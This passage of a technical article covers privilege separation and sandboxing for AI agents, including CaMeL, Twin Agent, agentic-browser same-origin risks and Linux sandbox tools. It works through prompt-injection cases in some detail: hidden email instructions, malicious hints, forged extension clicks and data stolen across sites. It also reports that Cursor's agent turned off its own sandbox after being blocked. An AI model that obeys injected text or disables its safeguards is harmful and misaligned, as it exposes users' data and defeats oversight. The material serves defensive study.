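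OpenSSH's developers are still improving the split. Their 2024 announcement, *Splitting sshd*, sets the goal of putting all privileged code in a separate program from the unprivileged code. *Release 10.0* moved the login code into its own program, so it shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection. In July 2026, *release 10.4* added stricter checks on data passed between the processes.

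The design works only if the channel between the processes is narrow and the monitor checks each request without trusting the process that sent it. A narrow channel limits the harm an attacker can do by sending requests through it. Allowing requests to sign one hash is narrow enough, but allowing requests to run any command as root would make the split pointless. The monitor can check a login without trusting the sender because a password is right or wrong no matter who passes it on.

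### Splitting an email agent

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, applied the idea to an agent that summarizes email. They divided the agent into a reader and an actor. The reader receives the raw messages, and its only tool stores a summary. The actor can send email but receives only what the reader has stored. In the full version, the reader writes its summary in JSON, a structured text format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

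The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different attacks that had succeeded there and ran them against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 (2.83%) worked. They then tried those 649 on three other designs.

| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
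|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 of 649 | 100%, by selection |
| Single agent with JSON output | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with JSON output | 0 of 649 | 0% |

JSON output alone helped much less than separating the agents because the same agent still read the raw email and could send messages. It was weakest against attempts to steal budget figures, 28.3% of which still succeeded. Adding JSON output to the separated agents may have made no difference, since the drop from two successful attacks to none could easily be chance.

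The comparison somewhat favors the new designs. Models don't respond the same way every time, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed if Cheng and Tsao had rerun them against the single agent. The attackers also wrote them for a single agent. Nobody tried to write an email whose summary would carry a malicious instruction to the actor, as an attacker who knew about the split would.

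Such an attack looks possible, because injected content reached 63.7% of the summaries in the full version. A filter checked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but it only logged matches and let every summary through. The attacks failed because the actor didn't follow the injected text.

Cheng and Tsao describe the defense as structural and say it holds however convincing the injected text is. That is true of the reader, because it has no tool for sending email. The actor has that tool and reads text that an attacker can influence, so its safety still depends partly on the model. OpenSSH's monitor checks a password with ordinary code, but the actor has no comparable way to check a summary.

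The test also doesn't show whether the split agent is useful. The user only wanted a summary, so the actor never had a legitimate reason to send anything, and an actor that always refused to send email would also have scored 0%. Cheng and Tsao don't report how many tasks their agent completed.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

A stricter design keeps outside text away from any model that decides what to do. In the basic arrangement, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

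Suppose Alice asks her agent to email Ben the amount of the latest electricity bill. The privileged model receives only her request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program like this:

```
bill = search_mail("latest electricity bill")
amount = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", bill)
send_email(to="ben@example.com", body=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program. It stores the text of the bill in the variable `bill`, which the privileged model never reads. If an attacker hid an instruction in the bill to forward Alice's mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for sending mail and can't add a line to the program.

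The attacker could still make the quarantined model return something other than the amount. The interpreter therefore tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both against security policies before each tool call. A policy might stop the program from emailing private data to someone who may not read it, but it wouldn't necessarily stop Ben from receiving a false amount.

Fixing the plan in advance defeats many attacks without any policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a common test of agents that use tools. In 97 of them, the attack required an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain. For example, if Alice asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program has no step that sends money.

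The policies make CaMeL much less useful. When Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the tasks without policies and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the completion rate fell from 70.8% to 37.5%. No attack succeeded in the completed runs with policies on. The figures are imprecise because each model attempted only 16 tasks, three times each.

CaMeL also struggles when the agent has to adapt to what it finds. The privileged model must know the format of a tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add that information to the tool descriptions. CaMeL also takes extra time, because a task may require writing a program, correcting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on another defense, describes this overhead as substantial.

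CaMeL seems to hurt performance less with better models. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the policies off for these tests, so the full drop could be larger.

Their main finding is that several agents can be unsafe together even when each one uses CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applications, telling agents to email the records to an outside address. Then they asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the records. The coordinator didn't follow the hidden instruction, but the summary it passed to a messaging agent still contained it. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged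 model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with the fix.

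Older models account for most of that improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result doesn't show it would resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's advantage with such models is that its protection depends less on their own resistance to attacks.

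CaMeL still depends on correct software and policies. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't track information across repeated attempts at a program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough attempts could reveal all of it. The survey *SoK* (2026) points out that information flows that the policies allow individually could be harmful in combination.

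### Twin Agent: a limit on what crosses

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets some outside information reach the agent that acts, but limits its length. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. Those are left to a Safe Agent, which doesn't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next, of at most 100 or 200 characters depending on the test. A separate detector blocks suspicious hints.

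Because the Explore Agent knows what the Safe Agent has done, it can send only the missing information instead of summarizing the whole document. For a software bug, this hint might name the function that returns the wrong value. The Safe Agent then inspects the code, makes the change and tests it.

The table shows results on two sets of tasks. In the first, agents fix bugs described in reports that also contain injected instructions to delete a file or write a secret code into a file. The second is AgentDojo.

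| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | No defense | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defense | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

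The design without hints closes the channel completely, so the agent never learns what the bug report describes. This keeps it from following the attacker's instructions, but also from fixing the bug. CaMeL's score is slightly too low because Hu and colleagues gave it only three attempts per program instead of the usual ten. They give its originally reported score as about 35%, still far below Twin Agent's.

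Twin Agent makes agents less useful on some kinds of tasks. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the completion rate fell from 90.5% without a defense to 66.7% with Twin Agent, although the attack success rate fell from 92.4% to zero. Running Twin Agent on the bug-fixing tasks with hints of up to 100 characters cost about twice as much as running one agent.

Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the system works. They used another model to write and refine malicious hints, then put them into the bug reports with an instruction to copy them. When the researchers tested the copying step separately, the Explore Agent copied the hints every time. In full runs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). No attack succeeded when the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, so the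 original successes seem to have been largely due to chance.

Limiting the length of hints works because strong models usually resist short injections. In the tests, allowing longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack. Even so, a 100-character hint has room for a thief's account number and an amount, since an IBAN, the account number used for payments in Europe, has at most 34 characters. Twin Agent makes it harder to persuade the Safe Agent to pay, but it doesn't limit the loss if a hint succeeds, and it has no formal guarantee of security.

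### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, doubts that restricting privileges makes software secure. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He accepts that it may reduce the damage from some security holes, but the holes remain and programmers still have to fix them.

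One of his examples is a small program that looked up website addresses for the Netscape browser. Researchers confined it so that it couldn't read the user's disk. An attacker who exploited a bug in it could still give the browser false addresses and take over the user's web connections, so the bug still needed fixing.

Bernstein makes the same criticism of his own work. He had split qmail into parts that ran under several user accounts, and once advertised this as a security feature. But an attacker who took control of the part that delivers outgoing mail could read and change all of that mail without becoming root. Bernstein credits qmail's security record to its small number of bugs and says its restricted privileges didn't help at all.

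The blog post *Qmail retrospective* (2025) replies that reducing harm is valuable even if somebody still has to fix the bug. An attacker who crashes an online shop does less damage than one who steals its customers' names, addresses and card details. OpenSSH supports this reply, because the five flaws still needed fixing, but an attacker who found one first would not have become root on a server with the split.

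The reply is even stronger for agents, because nobody knows how to remove the underlying flaw. A programmer can fix a particular hole in the code that handles a compressed file, but training only makes a model less likely to obey injected instructions. Limiting the damage is therefore useful for as long as the agent reads outside text.

Bernstein wants to divide programs so that most of the code can't violate the user's security requirements, whatever bugs it has. His example is a program that converts a JPEG image into a bitmap. If the program can only read that one image and output the result, an attacker who takes it over can only control what picture comes out, which they could already do by sending a different image.

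OpenSSH comes close to this standard before login because each unprivileged process serves a single connection. An attacker who takes over one of these processes mostly gains control over their own login attempt, but may also be able to open network connections from the server.

Cheng and Tsao's reader falls further short because it can read ten emails together. A stranger's message could make it omit a warning from Alice's bank or change what it reports about an invoice, without involving the actor. Using a separate reader for each message would prevent this if ordinary code combined the summaries, but it would require more model calls and make it harder to follow a conversation across several emails.

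### "Do what this email asks"

These designs work best when Alice's request determines the action and the outside text only supplies details. They work less well when her accountant emails a list of chores and Alice tells her agent to do them, because the email then has to determine the actions.

If the work were split between a reader and an actor, the chores would reach the actor in the field for action items. The actor can't do the task if it ignores that field, but if it carries out whatever appears there, anyone who can pass as the accountant can control the actor. Cheng and Tsao didn't test this kind of request.

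Twin Agent has a similar difficulty. In the bug-fixing tests, Hu and colleagues told the Safe Agent to treat hints as background information, not commands. That works for software because the agent can compare a hint with the code and see whether the bug exists. But Alice's mailbox may contain nothing that shows whether her accountant really wants €480 sent to a new account.

CaMeL was tested on an AgentDojo banking task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model has to write its plan before the file is read. In two runs without policies, it wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools, whatever the file contained. The program then handled the attacker's instructions like any others, which let them control every tool even though the privileged model never read them.

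Garby and colleagues found a similar problem in an agent they built. Its plan can "endorse" a piece of outside text, which means treating it as trusted for a particular purpose. Across 1,296 runs with attacks, only two attacks succeeded, both on a task that required the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack, but it also couldn't make a genuine payment from a file.

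Tracking where data came from can't solve this, because the real request and the false one both come from the file. CaMeL's designers also saw a payment attack of this kind succeed, and they treat it as outside their system's scope. Garby and colleagues consider such cases a limit of the whole approach.

Alice can avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance which requests her agent may carry out. CaMeL lets outside text choose between actions already in the plan, but not add new ones. She could tell the agent to send a receipt to the accountant's known address if the email asks for one, to move their next meeting if it asks for that, and to show her anything else. Somebody who forged the email could then get the agent to send the real accountant a receipt or disrupt Alice's calendar.

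That list does the same job as the table of requests in OpenSSH's monitor. It is less convenient than "do what this email asks" because Alice has to anticipate what her accountant might want. A request to pay a new account isn't on the list, so the agent would show it to her, and she would have to check whether the accountant really sent it.

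## Sandboxing in web browsers and agents that cross sites

Web browsers also depend on privilege separation, because almost every page Alice opens contains a program written by a stranger. These programs, mostly written in JavaScript, run on her laptop while her bank and mailbox are open in other tabs. The browser keeps them away from her files and from other sites' data. An agent built into the browser can carry data from one site to another, and Alice often wants it to.

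### The same-origin rule

A page's origin consists of its scheme (usually http or https), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read another origin's data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that two pages in the same folder of a site share an origin, but the http and https versions of one page don't. The policy covers only automatic transfers. If Alice copies an account number from her bank's page and pastes it into a shop's, the browser treats that as her decision.

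The rule restricts reading more than sending. A shop's page can show an image from another site, embed another site's page in a frame, or submit a form to it, and the browser may attach Alice's cookies for that site. Two old attacks exploit this arrangement:

- Cross-site scripting (XSS): the attacker gets a script into a page of a site Alice trusts, for instance by posting it as a comment. The browser takes it for the site's own script, so it can read whatever the page can.
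- Cross-site request forgery (CSRF): the attacker's page sends a request to a site where Alice is logged in. Her cookies go with it, so the site may change her delivery address as if she had asked. The attacker's page can't read the reply.

Sites prevent most cross-site scripting by converting visitors' text so that the browser displays it instead of running it. They guard against forged requests by including in their forms a secret value that other sites can't read. Some browsers also leave many cookies out of requests that another site started.

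### A privileged process and sandboxed pages

The same-origin rule protects Alice only if the code that enforces it works. Until 2008, most browsers ran as a single process with all the user's authority, so a bug in the image decoder could let a web page install malware. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes how Chromium, the open-source browser that Google builds Chrome from, split this work among separate processes.

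A privileged browser process keeps the cookies, saved passwords and network connections, and draws the address bar. Page processes read the HTML, run the scripts and decode the images, then return a finished picture for display. The operating system runs each page process in a sandbox that blocks nearly all direct access to files. When Alice uploads a photo, the browser process shows the file picker and gives the page process access only to the photo she chooses.

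The division applies even to the small icon a site shows in its tab. The browser process downloads the icon but doesn't decode it, because image decoders have a long history of bugs. It sends the file to a page process and gets back a plain bitmap, much as in Bernstein's example of a confined JPEG converter.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008, and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run any code, 38 (70%) would have been inside the sandbox and 11 in the browser process. They could not classify the other five. In eight of the 11, the browser had passed unchecked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would probably not have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser has to make calls to the operating system.

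The 70% is an estimate about other browsers' bugs by people who then worked for Google, but a bug in Chromium soon tested its design. Before the first public release, Chromium's developers learned that their XML library let a page request content it had no right to see. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk but allowed requests for other sites' pages, because the design treated the whole web as one party. An attacker who took over a page process could have obtained every site's cookies and all the saved passwords.

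### One process for each site

Chrome closed much of this gap in 2018 by giving each site its own process. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the change, which took almost 450,000 lines of code. If a news page embeds a frame from a video site, two processes now draw the page. The browser process records which site each page process belongs to and blocks that process from getting another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. It also filters out many responses from other sites before they reach the page process.

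A site is broader than an origin. For example, mail.example.com and shop.example.com belong to the same site and may share a process, so site isolation doesn't protect one from the other. Chrome's developers accepted this because some pages change their origin while running, and a stricter boundary would have broken those pages.

The work became urgent in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre, an attack that uses the processor's timing to read memory elsewhere in the same process. Spectre needs no bug in the browser, so the developers couldn't patch it like an ordinary flaw, but they could move the data worth stealing into a different process.

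Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy, and they argue that the design of site isolation limits the damage such bugs can do. Reports of new bypasses fell from nine in the six months before site isolation launched to two in the six months after. Those numbers are small, and researchers may have turned to other targets. For instance, 14 later bugs exposed images or media from other sites, which site isolation doesn't protect.

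Site Isolation added modest overhead. In data from Chrome users, the median number of page processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, and total memory use rose by 9% to 13%. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to start showing their content, though going back to a recent page slowed more noticeably. Phones have less memory, and Chrome on Android isolates only the sites that users log into, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

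### One attack through the layers

Suppose Alice opens a recipe page whose owner knows of an unpatched bug in Chrome's image decoder.

1. The browser process starts a page process for the recipe site. A malicious image triggers the bug, and the attacker can now run any code in that process.
2. The attacker's code can read everything in the process, including images and scripts from other sites. It can contact servers on the internet and draw a copy of Alice's bank inside the tab, but the address bar still shows the recipe site.
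3. The code tries to open Alice's SSH key. The operating system refuses because of the sandbox, and the browser process refuses because Alice never selected that file.
4. The code loads her bank in a frame. Chrome puts the bank's page in another process, whose memory the attacker can't read.
5. The code sends the browser process a false message that claims to come from the bank's page and asks for the bank's cookies. The browser process checks its own record, sees that the message came from the recipe site's process, and refuses.

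To get further, the attacker needs a second flaw. A bug in the browser process or the operating system's kernel could expose Alice's files. A mistake in how Chrome assigns pages to processes could expose another site's data. Chrome's developers fixed one such mistake that let an attacker use an address for data created inside a page to get into the victim site's process.

### Why an agent needs no second flaw

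If Alice's browser has an agent, the owner of the recipe page may not need either bug. Suppose she asks for a summary of the recipe, and the page contains hidden instructions for the agent to open her mailbox, find the latest message from her bank and paste it into the comment box. The agent opens the mailbox with her cookies, reads the message, returns to the recipe page and types the message there. Each page process has stayed within its own site, and the browser process has received only clicks and typing that could have come from Alice. The message crossed from one site to the other in the agent's conversation history, which the same-origin rule doesn't cover.

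Google Cloud recommends that employees and agents work together in the browser because it holds the context of an employee's workday. An attacker who can steer the agent gets that context too.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports tests of seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. Four agents read frames from other sites: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. Firefox sent its assistant only the text of the outer page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that when an agent reads across sites, the same-origin rule is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

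They also built a working attack on Atlas, in which the agent copied the contents of another site's frame into a form that automatically sent them to the attacker. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. This attack requires a target site that lets other pages embed it, which many banks don't. But an advertisement in a frame could use the same method to attack the page around it.

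Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leak data in this way. In each run, the agent handled private information on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then did a routine task on another page that contained injected instructions to publish that information. Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%), by a count of the individual results. The researchers wrote those injections by hand. On open-source browsers, they could also refine the injections automatically, which usually made them work better.

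These rates are far higher than those in the browser tests of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, in which no attack succeeded. The tests used different products, models and attacks, so the results don't contradict each other. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to reveal sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026).

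Data can also leak without an attacker. When Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame inside another site's page and asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of everything visible, it copied the private data into the outer page every time. It didn't do this when it visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

### Trail of Bits' comparison with older attacks

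The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and published its findings in January 2026 as *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The company traced the problem to four kinds of data flow: outside text enters the agent's conversation, private data from a site enters it, the agent changes something on a site or in the browser, and data from the conversation is sent to the internet. Outside text, private data and a way to send data out make up Willison's combination for stealing data, and in a browser the theft can extend to any site where the user is logged in. Outside text can mislead the user even without the other two.

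In one test, a text file on the code-sharing site GitHub made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The file also contained an instruction to describe it as a document about butterflies if the user asked for a summary. In another test, a web page made the agent open a login link that signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the attacker could later read whatever the user entered. An Instagram direct message was enough to steal contact names or parts of other messages when the user asked for a summary.

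Limits on which sites the agent could contact didn't reliably stop the leaks. The researchers had an agent read a user's name on one site and then open an invented Wikipedia address that began with that name. Wikipedia was a permitted site, but the browser had to look up the address before connecting, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the name.

Trail of Bits compares these attacks to cross-site scripting and request forgery. The comparison also helps show why the old defenses don't carry over.

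| | In an ordinary browser | With an agent | Why the old defense falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | The browser runs a stranger's text as the site's script | The model follows a stranger's text as an instruction | Converting symbols makes a script harmless, but no conversion does that for a sentence the model still has to understand |
| Request forgery | A hostile page triggers a request that carries the user's cookies | Hostile text sends the agent to another site with the user's cookies | The agent loads the site's real page, including any secret value in its forms |

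Trail of Bits calls the theft of data from another site through an agent functionally identical to cross-site request forgery. The theft is worse in one respect, because the agent can read the site's response and pass it to the attacker. An attacker who forges a request can change something on a bank's site, for example, but never sees the response.

The company showed that the attacks were possible in some agentic browsers, but it gave no success rates. It didn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. It also found that many of these browsers used versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security fixes. Injected text could send an agent in one of these outdated browsers to a page that exploits a known bug, which would combine the new attack with the older one on the recipe page.

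### Claude for Chrome and forged clicks

Attackers can also reach a browser agent through another extension, a small program that adds features to the browser. In spring 2026 LayerX reported a flaw it named ClaudeBleed in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension checked that commands came from claude.ai, but not which script on the site had sent them. LayerX showed that a second extension could put a script there and have Claude act in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub.

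In May Anthropic restricted such commands to nine fixed tasks. The security company Manifold then found that a script could still start one of these tasks by forging a click, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Browsers label each click as coming from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check the label. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

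By default, Claude still asked for approval before it read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold reported the problem on May 21, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying issue. The flaw was still there on July 14, when The Hacker News inspected the current version. Manifold had shown that the extension accepted a forged click, but not that an attacker had obtained anyone's mail.

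Even a model that resisted prompt injection perfectly would not have prevented this attack, because the forged click loaded Anthropic's own instructions. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes later research in which malicious extensions could manipulate other agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs of this kind, which vendors can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which patches don't change.

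Some coding assistants have also weakened file protection. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes how the assistants' makers relaxed ordinary browser rules so that an assistant could preview a project. In VS Code, Codex and Claude Desktop, a local file opened with one click could read the rest of the disk, including SSH keys. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on October 29. In Cursor, a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor fixed its flaw on October 1.

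### Ten shops: separate profiles and site limits

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Willison repeated that he expected nobody could build an agentic browser extension safely. Most of the defenses proposed since then limit what injected text can achieve, though they don't make a model immune to it. A shopping task shows how well they do this. Alice asks her agent to compare the price of a coffee machine at ten shops and buy it from the cheapest. At one shop, a customer review contains hidden instructions.

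Trail of Bits recommends running the agent in a separate browser without the user's cookies. This works very well for the comparison, because an agent that isn't logged in to Alice's mailbox can't read it, whatever the review contains. The review can still mislead the agent, for instance with a false claim that another shop charges €60 for delivery.

Payment is harder because the agent needs an account or a card. Alice could use the separate browser to log in only to the chosen shop. An attacker who steered the agent could then misuse her shop account, but not her mail. She should also start a new conversation for the purchase, because the old one contains the malicious review.

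Trail of Bits also proposes extending the same-origin rule to the agent's conversation. An agent that has read nothing may contact any site. Once it has read a page, it may contact only that page's origin, and after reading from several origins it may contact none. This would stop the theft of Alice's mail, but it would also prevent the shopping, because the agent couldn't open a second shop after opening the first. If it began with a web search, the results would count as several origins, and it couldn't open any shop.

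Alice could keep the rule by using a separate conversation for each of the ten shops, and ordinary code to collect the ten prices as numbers and pick the lowest. The malicious review could then distort only its own shop's price. But she would lose the agent's help with questions that comparing numbers can't answer, such as whether one shop's warranty is worth an extra €15.

Google's plan is less strict. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists for each task, one of origins the agent may only read and one of origins where it may also click and type. A separate component that never sees the content of web pages decides which sites are relevant, so the review can't directly cause it to add Alice's mailbox. Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes and permits only known public ones, which should block tricks like the invented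 Wikipedia address.

In the shopping task, all ten shops are relevant, and the agent will probably have to type into the search box at most of them, so the review could still cause the agent to carry data from one shop to another. If Alice is logged in at several, the data could include her address and past orders. Her mailbox should stay out of reach unless a shop emails her a login code that the agent has to fetch.

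The first version of Google's system tracked only the list of sites where the agent may read and write. That may help explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing Chrome about two months after Parker published the design, found that Gemini read frames from other origins. They also point out that Google hasn't explained how it decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision holds up against an attacker. Other vendors have published less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented sandboxing for Perplexity's Comet beyond measures against prompt injection, and no outside testing.

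### Ten shops: checking and confirming actions

Chrome also has a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, approve or reject each action the first one proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page. If the agent proposes opening Alice's medical records, the critic can reject the action because it has nothing to do with coffee machines.

The critic is much less useful against a bad purchase. "Add the coffee machine to the basket at the seventh shop" fits Alice's request, even if the agent chose that shop because of a false claim in the review. To check the choice, the critic would have to read the pages, which would expose it to the same injected text. Google tests these defenses with automated attacks and offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaching them, but Parker gives no success rates.

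Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain banking and medical sites, before it signs in with a saved password, and before it pays or sends a message. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list, so injected text can't influence it. For payments, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause", which suggests that Chrome first has to detect that a click would spend money. Claude for Chrome blocks its agent entirely from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

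A confirmation suits the ten-shop task because Alice has to confirm only one payment. If the browser shows the shop, the item, the total and the delivery address, she can notice that the parcel is going to a stranger, though she can't tell from that screen that another shop was €40 cheaper.

The confirmation also has to come from Alice herself, and the prompt has to show her accurate information. Claude for Chrome accepted forged clicks to start a task, and an approval box that accepted them would be useless. In GitHub Copilot's built-in browser, a page could make the address bar show GitHub's login address instead of its own, which would have misled a user who checked it.

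People tire of frequent permission prompts. Anthropic and Microsoft declined reports about the file-reading flaws in their coding tools because the tools first ask whether the user trusts a project. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that refusing to trust a project makes the assistant unusable, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'".

The defense with the best measured results, SOPGuard by Wang and colleagues, combines site limits with user confirmation. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and passes the labels on to whatever the model writes from it. If the agent is about to enter labeled text on a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In their BrowserOS tests, it reduced the violation rate to zero, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer, with no significant drop in the completion rate.

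A transfer that the user approves is not a violation under the paper's definition, so the result of zero violations doesn't measure how often people would approve a harmful transfer. This could be a real problem when Alice's agent visits ten shops. Once the agent has read the first shop's site, anything it writes may carry that shop's label, and Alice could get a warning at each of the other nine. She may be clicking "approve" without reading by the time the agent reaches the payment page.

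She could avoid most of those warnings by having a logged-out agent make the comparison and then buying the machine herself. She would have to type in her address and card number, but the malicious review could at worst send her to the wrong shop.

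## Sandboxing an agent on Linux

A coding agent is harder to sandbox than a web page. Chromium can block nearly all of a page's direct access to files because its developers know roughly what a page needs. A coding agent edits files, installs packages and runs programs it has just written, so its sandbox has to allow a lot. Linux has several sandboxing tools, and most products combine a few of them because each restricts something different.

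### What each tool restricts

| Tool | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Other users' private files and processes | The network, and any file that everyone may read | Shared with the host |
| Namespaces | Which files, processes and network connections a program can see | Everything inside the sandbox | Shared with the host |
| Seccomp filter | Which system calls a program can make | Which file or website a permitted call refers to | Shared with the host |
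| Landlock | Access to chosen folders and network ports | Which website the program contacts | Shared with the host |
| Container | Whatever its namespaces, filters and other settings restrict | Any folder or service its owner connects to it | Shared with the host |
| Virtual machine | Everything on the host that its owner hasn't shared | Shared folders and the network | Its own |

A separate account is the simplest choice because it needs no extra software, but a hijacked agent can still read anything that account can read and send it to any server on the internet.

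A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. In a mount namespace, whoever sets up the sandbox chooses which folders appear and which are read-only. If Alice's SSH folder isn't among them, a command inside the sandbox can't open it, even when running under her user ID. A process namespace hides programs running outside it, and a new network namespace has no connection to the outside until someone adds one.

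Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both set up namespaces with bubblewrap, a small open-source program. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex first makes the whole file system read-only, then makes the project folder writable again. If Codex crashes, the sandboxed processes stop too.

Bubblewrap doesn't need root because Linux can give an ordinary user root's powers only inside a new namespace. This feature exposes parts of the kernel that ordinary users otherwise can't reach, and attackers have exploited flaws there. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict the feature by default, which stops bubblewrap from working. Anthropic tells users to make an exception for bubblewrap alone. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program, which is riskier if Alice runs other software she doesn't fully trust.

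A seccomp filter checks each system call a program makes. It can check which call it is and any simple arguments, but not the file name that a call refers to. It can therefore stop a program from opening any network connections, but it can't allow one file and refuse another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a way to expose less of the kernel. Blocking a program's access to kernel code makes flaws in that code harder for the program to exploit.

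Landlock lets a program permanently give up some of its own access, for itself and any programs it then launches, before it starts anything risky. This doesn't require root. Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, describes it as an extra layer on top of the system's existing access controls, so it can only narrow what file permissions allow. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* lists rights over files, network ports and signals to other processes. It advises developers to use whichever of these the installed kernel supports, so the same agent may be less confined on an older kernel. Landlock's network rules filter by port, so they can't allow GitHub and block an attacker's server if both use the standard port for secure websites.

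A container, such as one made with Docker, combines namespaces, a seccomp filter, and limits on memory and processor time with its own set of files. It is more convenient than assembling the parts by hand, but its processes still run on the host's kernel.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own kernel. In every other arrangement in the table, the agent's commands make requests directly to the kernel that enforces the sandbox, so a serious flaw in that kernel can remove every restriction at once. To escape a virtual machine, an attacker who has taken over its kernel still needs a flaw in the software that simulates the computer.

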